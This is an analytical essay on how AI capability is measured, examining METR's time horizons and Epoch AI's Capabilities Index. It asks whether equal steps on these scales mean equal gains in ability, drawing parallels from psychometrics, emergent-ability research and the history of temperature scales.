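METR instead joins its tests by assigning each software task a length, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A new task can then go straight onto the scale without needing models that link it to the old ones.

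METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. They know little about the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the code. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and its own working time doesn't count.

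METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

ln(p/(1−p)) = a − b log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. Each doubling of the length lowers the logit by b. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is where it crosses 80. If an agent has a 50 percent horizon of eight hours and loses 0.7 logits per doubling, its 80 percent horizon is almost exactly two doublings shorter, at two hours.

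The same curve would give a 99 percent horizon, but METR doesn't report one. Measuring it would take many more short tasks, as the section on repeated trials described, and small errors in the curve have a much larger effect so far from the middle. The table shows three agents with the same 50 percent horizon.

| Logits lost per doubling | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
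| 0.6 | 8 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.7 | 8 hours | 2.0 hours | 5.1 minutes |
| 0.8 | 8 hours | 2.4 hours | 9.0 minutes |

The 80 percent horizons differ by a factor of 1.5, and the 99 percent horizons by a factor of nearly 4. METR expects the true horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, a reasonable extrapolation from the similar growth rates of the 50 and 80 percent horizons.

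### The time horizon meets its own ceiling

A time horizon can be any length in principle, but estimating a long one requires tasks that the agent often fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR warned that the new set still contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

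Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated set of tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours, but considered this too low by early March.

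The interval extends much further upward than downward for the same reason that a perfect score gives only a lower bound. Suppose we estimated an agent's horizon from ten 16-hour tasks alone, with its success rate falling by 0.7 logits per doubling of task length. Five successes would give a horizon of 16 hours, six would give 24 hours, and eight would give 63 hours, but ten would give no upper limit.

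On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Models had become too capable for the scale about 14 months after METR introduced it, and only about three months after METR published the larger set of tasks.

METR therefore built harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Others are open-ended, such as designing new evaluations, and success on them is a matter of judgment.

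### How much the horizons depend on the tasks

Changing the tasks can change a model's measured time horizon even when the model stays the same. In METR's January update, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR had also changed its testing software, but it attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although METR tested fewer models the second time.

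The human times are another source of error. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and relied on estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29 percent of all tasks in the set lacked valid human timings. Estimates are therefore most common at the top of the scale, where the leading models are.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data. METR treats each human completion time as exact and averages only the successful attempts. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals of the time horizons by 14 percent. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times alone suggest. If all the times were off by as much as individual people typically differ, the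 horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the doubling time stays the same. Errors that grow with task length would not cancel out. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, their times would make those tasks look easier than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

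### How well the two scales agree

Ho and colleagues checked their capability estimates against METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60 percent of the models that had both, then tested it on the others. The line explained 85 percent of the variation. It predicts a horizon of e^(3.69C−4.58) minutes for a model with capability C. For GPT-5, that is about three hours, compared with the 2.3 hours METR estimated from its original tasks.

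Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if they measure different things, so a high figure alone proves little. But scores on individual benchmarks also rise over time, and they generally predicted horizons less well than the combined scale, so combining many tests seems to remove some of the noise in each. The logit of the GPQA Diamond score reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both measurements.

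When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, this rule would predict about 50 hours for Astra and 100 for Fable 5.2. METR's January tasks could not test these predictions, because both are far above the 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. Since doubling the horizon adds only about five ECI points, a large error in hours can be a small error in points. The rule also leaves open whether a point or a doubling represents the same gain everywhere on its scale.

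### Weak links between easy and hard tests

In the Epoch AI dataset with the three mathematics benchmarks, more than 40 model versions have scores on both the OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. Only five have scores on both GSM8K and the OTIS Mock AIME, and none of the five scored above 7 percent on the OTIS Mock AIME.

Two of those five models show how uncertain such a link can be. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K and 1 percent on the competition problems, while GPT-4o mini scored 91 and 7 percent. If both benchmarks had a slope of 1, the difference in difficulty between them would be 7.0 units based on GPT-4's results, but only 4.9 based on GPT-4o mini's. The real fit is less fragile because it includes dozens of other benchmarks, many covering the same range. But the estimates of the gap between early and recent models still rely on relatively few models in the middle.

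The top of the scale is uncertain for a similar reason. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them come from the flat part of the curve near zero. If the best model scores 2 percent on a new test, the test's difficulty (the ability needed to score 50 percent) is 3.9 units above that model with a slope of 1, but only 1.9 units above it with a slope of 2. Scores this close to zero aren't enough to determine the slope. Results from stronger models can later correct both the slope and the difficulty. Epoch AI re-estimates everything together, so a model's ECI can change slightly without any new results for that model.

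Faulty answer keys cause a different error. The curve in the formula rises to 100 percent, so if errors in the key limit a flawless model to 90 percent, the fit will count the missing 10 points as a lack of capability.

### One number for uneven skills

ECI is based on the assumption that one number can describe how capable a model is. Models with almost the same index can differ greatly on a particular test. In Epoch AI's data, o3-mini (medium) and Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning both have an ECI of 138.6, but o3-mini scored 64 percent on the OTIS Mock AIME and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40 percent. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

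These are exceptions to a generally good fit. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81 percent of the variation on average. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general index. A model could have a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. The general index can therefore keep rising while one skill does not improve, and a specialized model may get a low general score despite excelling in its own field.

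The choice of benchmarks also determines how the index is weighted. If somebody split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count about twice as much, even though the questions and answers were the same. Developers can also inflate a model's index by optimizing for certain benchmarks, which Epoch AI counters partly by running its own tests. Epoch AI leaves out Elo-style leaderboards because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

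Time horizons have the same limitation, since METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in some other fields, but the horizons differed widely. The time a task takes humans also isn't always a good guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success on video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant work.

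METR's November update gives an example of this unevenness. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by the models useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But progress had continued on tasks with checkable answers.

### The cost of harder tests

Both scales can keep rising only if people keep adding harder tests. For METR, this gets more expensive as models improve, because the tasks have to take people longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

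If horizons doubled every four months, roughly the pace that METR measured for models since 2023, they would grow eightfold in a year. To keep up, tasks would have to lengthen from 32 hours to 256. A single attempt would take an expert more than six weeks of full-time work, and timing two people on each of fifty tasks would take about 25,600 hours. Newer models might be released before the results were ready.

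Evaluators could estimate human times instead of measuring them, as METR already does for most of its longest tasks, but then errors that grow with task length would be harder to detect. Stringing short tasks together doesn't make a longer task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Nguyen and Fithian add that new, longer tasks may not continue the pattern of the existing ones. Tasks that take people twice as long might be much harder for AI, or barely harder.

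ECI takes less work to extend because it uses scores others have already published and doesn't need human completion times. But it still needs difficult benchmarks with sound answer keys, and enough models with scores on both the new benchmarks and the old ones.

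## Whether equal steps on these scales are equal gains in ability

The best AI models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise over time in a roughly straight line, with a bend in 2024. Their time horizons, plotted in hours, curve upward ever more steeply. The two charts show nearly the same thing, even though progress looks steady on the first and explosive on the second. Five ECI points originally matched about one doubling of the time horizon, so ECI behaves like the horizon's logarithm. We can't tell which chart shows the true pace of progress without knowing on which scale equal steps are equal gains in ability.

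Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point jump in ECI should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, need not be linear in ECI.

METR claims less for its scale. METR's *Notes* (2026) list a piece by researcher Thomas Kwa on common misinterpretations of the measure and its limitations. Lewis, who argues that AI capability has no good unit, credits METR with repeatedly saying that results on its fairly tidy tasks do not carry over directly to other work. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI system can do a day of somebody's job. Even readers who accept this tend to conclude that AI ability is growing exponentially, which Lewis also objects to.

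Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to minutes, this step would be larger than all the progress in computing that led up to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that the example is a little unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its estimate was very uncertain. On the 80 percent horizon, the step was only about 40 percent as large as everything before it. But any quantity that keeps doubling gains as much in each doubling period as it had at the start of that period. One reader replied that the oddity disappears on a logarithmic chart. A logarithmic scale makes the chart easier to read, but it doesn't show whether ability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm.

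### Where ECI gets its equal steps

ECI avoids this oddity, but its link function determines the size of its intervals. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes the step from 27 to 50 percent one unit and the step from 27 to 88 percent three units. Lewis argues that the analyst assumes these sizes rather than discovering them.

A change of scale shows how little we can learn from the scores alone about whether equal steps are equal gains in ability. Suppose we replace each capability C with 2^((C−150)/5), which doubles with every five-point increase in C, and transform each benchmark's difficulty the same way.

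| Model | ECI | Rescaled index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 13.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 27.9 |

If C′ and D′ are the rescaled capability and difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, the expected score is 1/(1 + (D′/C′)^(7.2α)). This predicts the same scores as before, so benchmark results can't be used to choose between the two versions. But a linear trend on the original index becomes exponential on the rescaled one. On the rescaled index, Fable 5.2's lead over Astra is as large as all earlier gains combined.

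The published index gives equal differences a definite meaning. A five-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI and about 1.5 on WeirdML, wherever the model starts. If all tests had the same slope, the factor would be the same on every test. Lewis accepts that such a scale would have real intervals, but says they would be intervals in the odds of answering test questions correctly. Nobody has justified treating those as intervals of mathematical or general ability.

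Other link functions also fit. Lewis cites a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which the logistic curve explained 86.4 percent of the variation in scores and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent explained 86.8 percent. As Lewis says, this choice matters little for the overall picture, because the chart looks similar even when ranks replace the ECI values. The more serious assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

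### Whether human time grows exponentially with difficulty

Lewis also suggests why time horizons grow exponentially. Suppose the time people need for a task grows tenfold with each unit of difficulty. Tasks of six minutes, one hour and ten hours are then one unit apart. If an AI system improved by one unit a year, its time horizon would grow tenfold each year, even though its ability grew at a constant rate.

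Some evidence supports this. Psychologists often model response times with a formula of this kind, and the time a METR task takes depends on who does it. Different people's times on the same task tend to vary by multiples, and METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its outside testers on tasks taken from METR's code.

Nguyen and Fithian tested part of the argument on METR's data. They estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, as Lewis's explanation requires, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So even on a logarithmic chart, equal steps in the time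 horizon are not always equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be new flat or steep stretches among longer tasks.

Their difficulties are in logits, so this test also depends on a link function. They noticed that, by coincidence, a plot of the systems' estimated abilities in logits, suitably rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's logarithmic chart. It matched more closely than their own corrected time horizons did. METR's chart was already close to a chart of logits, so its resemblance to ECI is weaker support for either scale than it looks.

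The opposite argument is that time may be the natural unit, since employers pay for work by the hour, and that steady gains on a test would then represent exponential gains in ability. Lewis answers that, by the same reasoning, a child who progressed from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics would have become many orders of magnitude better at mathematics. That sounds odd, but it doesn't settle the question, because the test results are consistent with both steady and exponential gains in ability.

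### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew 90 percent faster from April 2024, and that growth in time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The second finding means that time horizons began doubling more quickly. A chart in hours would show acceleration even if the doubling time were constant.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later models. On three of the measures (ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks), two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. On the fourth, an index built from WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

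Lewis suggests that new tests could have produced some of this. Benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, so they separate models more sharply. Many also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. METR's tasks also include two different kinds. The shortest quarter are mostly single actions, while most of the others require many actions in sequence. The trend becomes steeper at about the point where models move from the first group to the second.

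For example, if a system's success rate on single actions rises from 90 to 95 percent, its logit rises by 0.75. Its success rate on tasks that require 20 such actions in a row then rises from 12 to 36 percent, a gain of 1.40 logits. An analyst who assumed that both kinds of task separated systems equally well would think the same improvement was 1.9 times as large on the long tasks.

METR's method is vulnerable to this error because it fits one slope per agent across all its tasks. Lewis reports that changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeds at every short task it failed *lowers* its 50 percent horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter length.

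ECI is less prone to this distortion because it estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. A benchmark with a steeper slope doesn't by itself exaggerate progress on ECI, unless the benchmarks' curves have different shapes or the newer ones measure a different mix of skills. Lewis acknowledges that a real acceleration would fit the data equally well and calls the case for an artifact far from conclusive.

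Epoch AI's other two measures don't settle the matter. The mathematics index has a separate slope for every question and still accelerated, but only one of its benchmarks predates 2024. WeirdML should be a good control because the test stayed the same, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. It also gives models just five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be limited to mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. The evidence for an acceleration is fairly strong in those fields but much weaker for ability in general.

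### The same dispute in psychology and education

Psychologists have argued about this for much longer. In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), the psychologist Joel Michell objected that his colleagues treat mental traits as quantities without checking that they are. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, which we can check by laying two rods end to end, but we can't combine two people's mathematical abilities this way. Ranking people by ability doesn't show that ability is a quantity, because things can have an order without having amounts.

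Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 how to test this indirectly. If performance depends on ability minus difficulty, the results must follow certain patterns. Suppose Ann does as well on a medium question as Ben does on a hard one, and Ben does as well on an easy question as Cleo does on a medium one. Then Ann must do as well on the easy question as Cleo does on the hard one. Real data can violate this rule. In a related reply to Michell in 2004, Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh argued that fitting item response models does test whether a trait is a quantity, along with the models' other assumptions. Even when data pass such tests, more than one scale is possible, because whenever a formula that subtracts difficulty from ability fits, a formula that divides ability by difficulty fits too. That is why the rescaled index above works as well as ECI.

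Michell also pointed out the paradox that if every question were perfectly sharp, so that everyone above a certain level succeeded and everyone below it failed, the results would reveal only the order of people's abilities. The intervals on an item response scale come from the gradual change in success rates, so they would vanish. Lewis mentions the possible answer that a perfectly sharp question is not a better instrument, because a success rate of 70 percent carries more information than a bare pass.

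In education, the choice of scale affects conclusions about inequality. Suppose one child scores 20 in kindergarten and 60 in third grade, while another scores 30 and then 80. The gap has doubled from 10 points to 20. On a logarithmic scale it has shrunk, because the second child's score was 50 percent higher in kindergarten but only 33 percent higher in third grade. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang studied this problem in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), using two large American surveys. Plausible changes of scale that kept every child in the same order reversed the growth of the reading gap in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. Bond and Lang concluded that the scales probably produced all the apparent growth up to first grade.

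### Abrupt gains that vanish under another metric

AI researchers had a similar argument about sudden jumps. Several teams had reported "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

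For example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, steady improvement per token looks like this:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |

The middle column falls by the same amount each time, while the last column seems to show an ability appearing suddenly. Schaeffer's team found this pattern in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The jumps became smooth when the team instead counted wrong tokens. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. The team also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition systems by choosing a suitable metric.

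*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), a later paper by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, compared models by their prediction error during training. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until that error fell below a threshold and then rose, even under smooth metrics. The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters, since a customer who needs a correct invoice total gains nothing when the number of wrong digits falls from five to three.

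### A speed-up measured in index points

The size of a step on these scales now matters for policy. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The estimate relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

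Other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

Multiplying all AECI scores by a constant would leave the ratio of 1.9 unchanged, but stretching one part of the scale more than another could change it. The speed-up would disappear entirely if a point above the October 2025 level represented only about 53 percent as much ability as a point below it. The 1.5-fold difference between old and new benchmark slopes could not cause that much distortion, even if the index corrected for none of it. A moderate distortion could still reduce the speed-up from roughly double to a smaller increase.

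The size of a speed-up also depends on the date chosen for the break in the trend. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its trend had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the break came at Opus 4.5 and by 4.28 if it came at Opus 4.6. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well.

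A steeper slope also doesn't show what caused it. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, the later change might be the same shift to large-scale training of reasoning models, which Anthropic made a year after OpenAI.

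Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If ability is measured in hours, a constant doubling time means the rate of progress also doubles each period, so a company would soon meet the speed condition without any change in its trend. On a logarithmic scale, the same trend is a constant rate of progress and would not meet the condition. The threshold therefore has a clear meaning only if the policy specifies the scale.

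Cotra then estimates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Training compute also contributes to progress, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Experiments need compute too, so the speed-up in researchers' labor is roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times after allowing for uncertainty. These steps magnify any error in the slope. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall ratio of 1.3 or 3. Under Cotra's assumptions, a ratio of 1.3 implies a labor speed-up of 2.1 to 2.6 times, and a ratio of 3 implies 16 to 25 times.

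Some questions about acceleration do not depend on the unit. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which a higher ECI provides more research labor, which raises ECI further. If we stretched the top of the index, each point would add less labor, but the same labor would add more points, and the two changes would cancel out. Stretching the index would therefore not change whether the amount of research labor grows faster and faster, though it could change whether ECI does.

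### Money as a unit

Lewis's least bad candidate for an outside unit is economic value. What customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more able the model is. In a precedent from education, a 2018 paper by Bond and Lang rescaled children's test scores by the amount of schooling that children with each score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap between Black and white children was large but did not grow as the children got older.

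However, economic measures of AI are hard to interpret. Prices depend on competition as well as quality, and companies may take years to use a new ability. METR's studies found that AI slowed software engineers by 20 percent when time horizons were about one hour and sped them up by 20 percent when time horizons were about five hours, though these results have many caveats. Another METR study found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Employment figures so far show little effect, although AI companies' revenue is growing roughly exponentially.

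Horizons for real work inside AI companies are also much shorter than the index implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80 percent horizons extrapolated from ECI with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. This is probably partly because the companies' tasks are messier, but the conversion from ECI may also be inaccurate.

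### How temperature got its unit

Early thermometers had the same problem as AI tests. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang reproduces a table from the 1830s that compares thermometers filled with different liquids. Their makers had set them all to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol thermometer read 44 and the water thermometer read 26. Each thermometer put the halfway point at a different temperature, and nobody could check the readings against the true temperature.

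Careful comparisons of thermometers helped, but the solution came from theory. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based a temperature scale on the fact that an ideal heat engine's efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between, whatever substance is inside. If such an engine takes in 400 joules from a hot body and gives off 300 to a cold one, the hot body's absolute temperature is 4/3 of the cold one's. His scale has a true zero and doesn't depend on any particular liquid.

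Lewis wonders whether the regular relationship between training compute and prediction error could play a similar role for AI. But a developer who can match an old model with a tenth of the compute has become ten times as efficient, and a model trained with the full amount isn't necessarily ten times as able. AI also lacks fixed reference points like the temperatures at which water freezes and boils, and its existing scales disagree far more than mercury and alcohol thermometers did.

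### Difficulty in bits

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes a unit from information theory. In the test, C-test ONE, models continue sequences, such as a list of countries in a certain order. An item's difficulty depends on the simplest rule that produces the right continuation. The difficulty is the number of bits needed to encode that rule, given the visible part of the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps needed to carry it out.

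A language model supplies the code lengths, so a rule to which the model assigns a high probability takes few bits. A rule with a probability of one in a billion takes about 30 bits. If carrying it out takes 1,024 tokens, that adds 10 bits, and the item's difficulty is about 40 bits. Each additional bit doubles the time that a systematic search through possible rules would need. Hernández-Orallo therefore argues that bits form a ratio scale, with a true zero for sequences that need no explanation.

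The test maker starts from the rule, so a small model can certify items that no current system can solve. The test excludes items with more than one reasonable continuation, such as *a, b, b, c, c*, where the next letter could be *c* or *d*. When twelve models took the test, harder items had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79, and the models' abilities correlated with ECI at 0.76.

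These correlations show that the test puts items and models in a sensible order, but they are not evidence that its steps are equal. The number of bits also depends on which language model supplies the probabilities, and it is only an upper limit, because there may be a simpler rule that nobody has found. Since a bit is a logarithm, the original dispute applies to bits too. A 10-bit gain can be described as the same gain wherever the model started, or as the ability to solve problems that need 1,024 times as much search.
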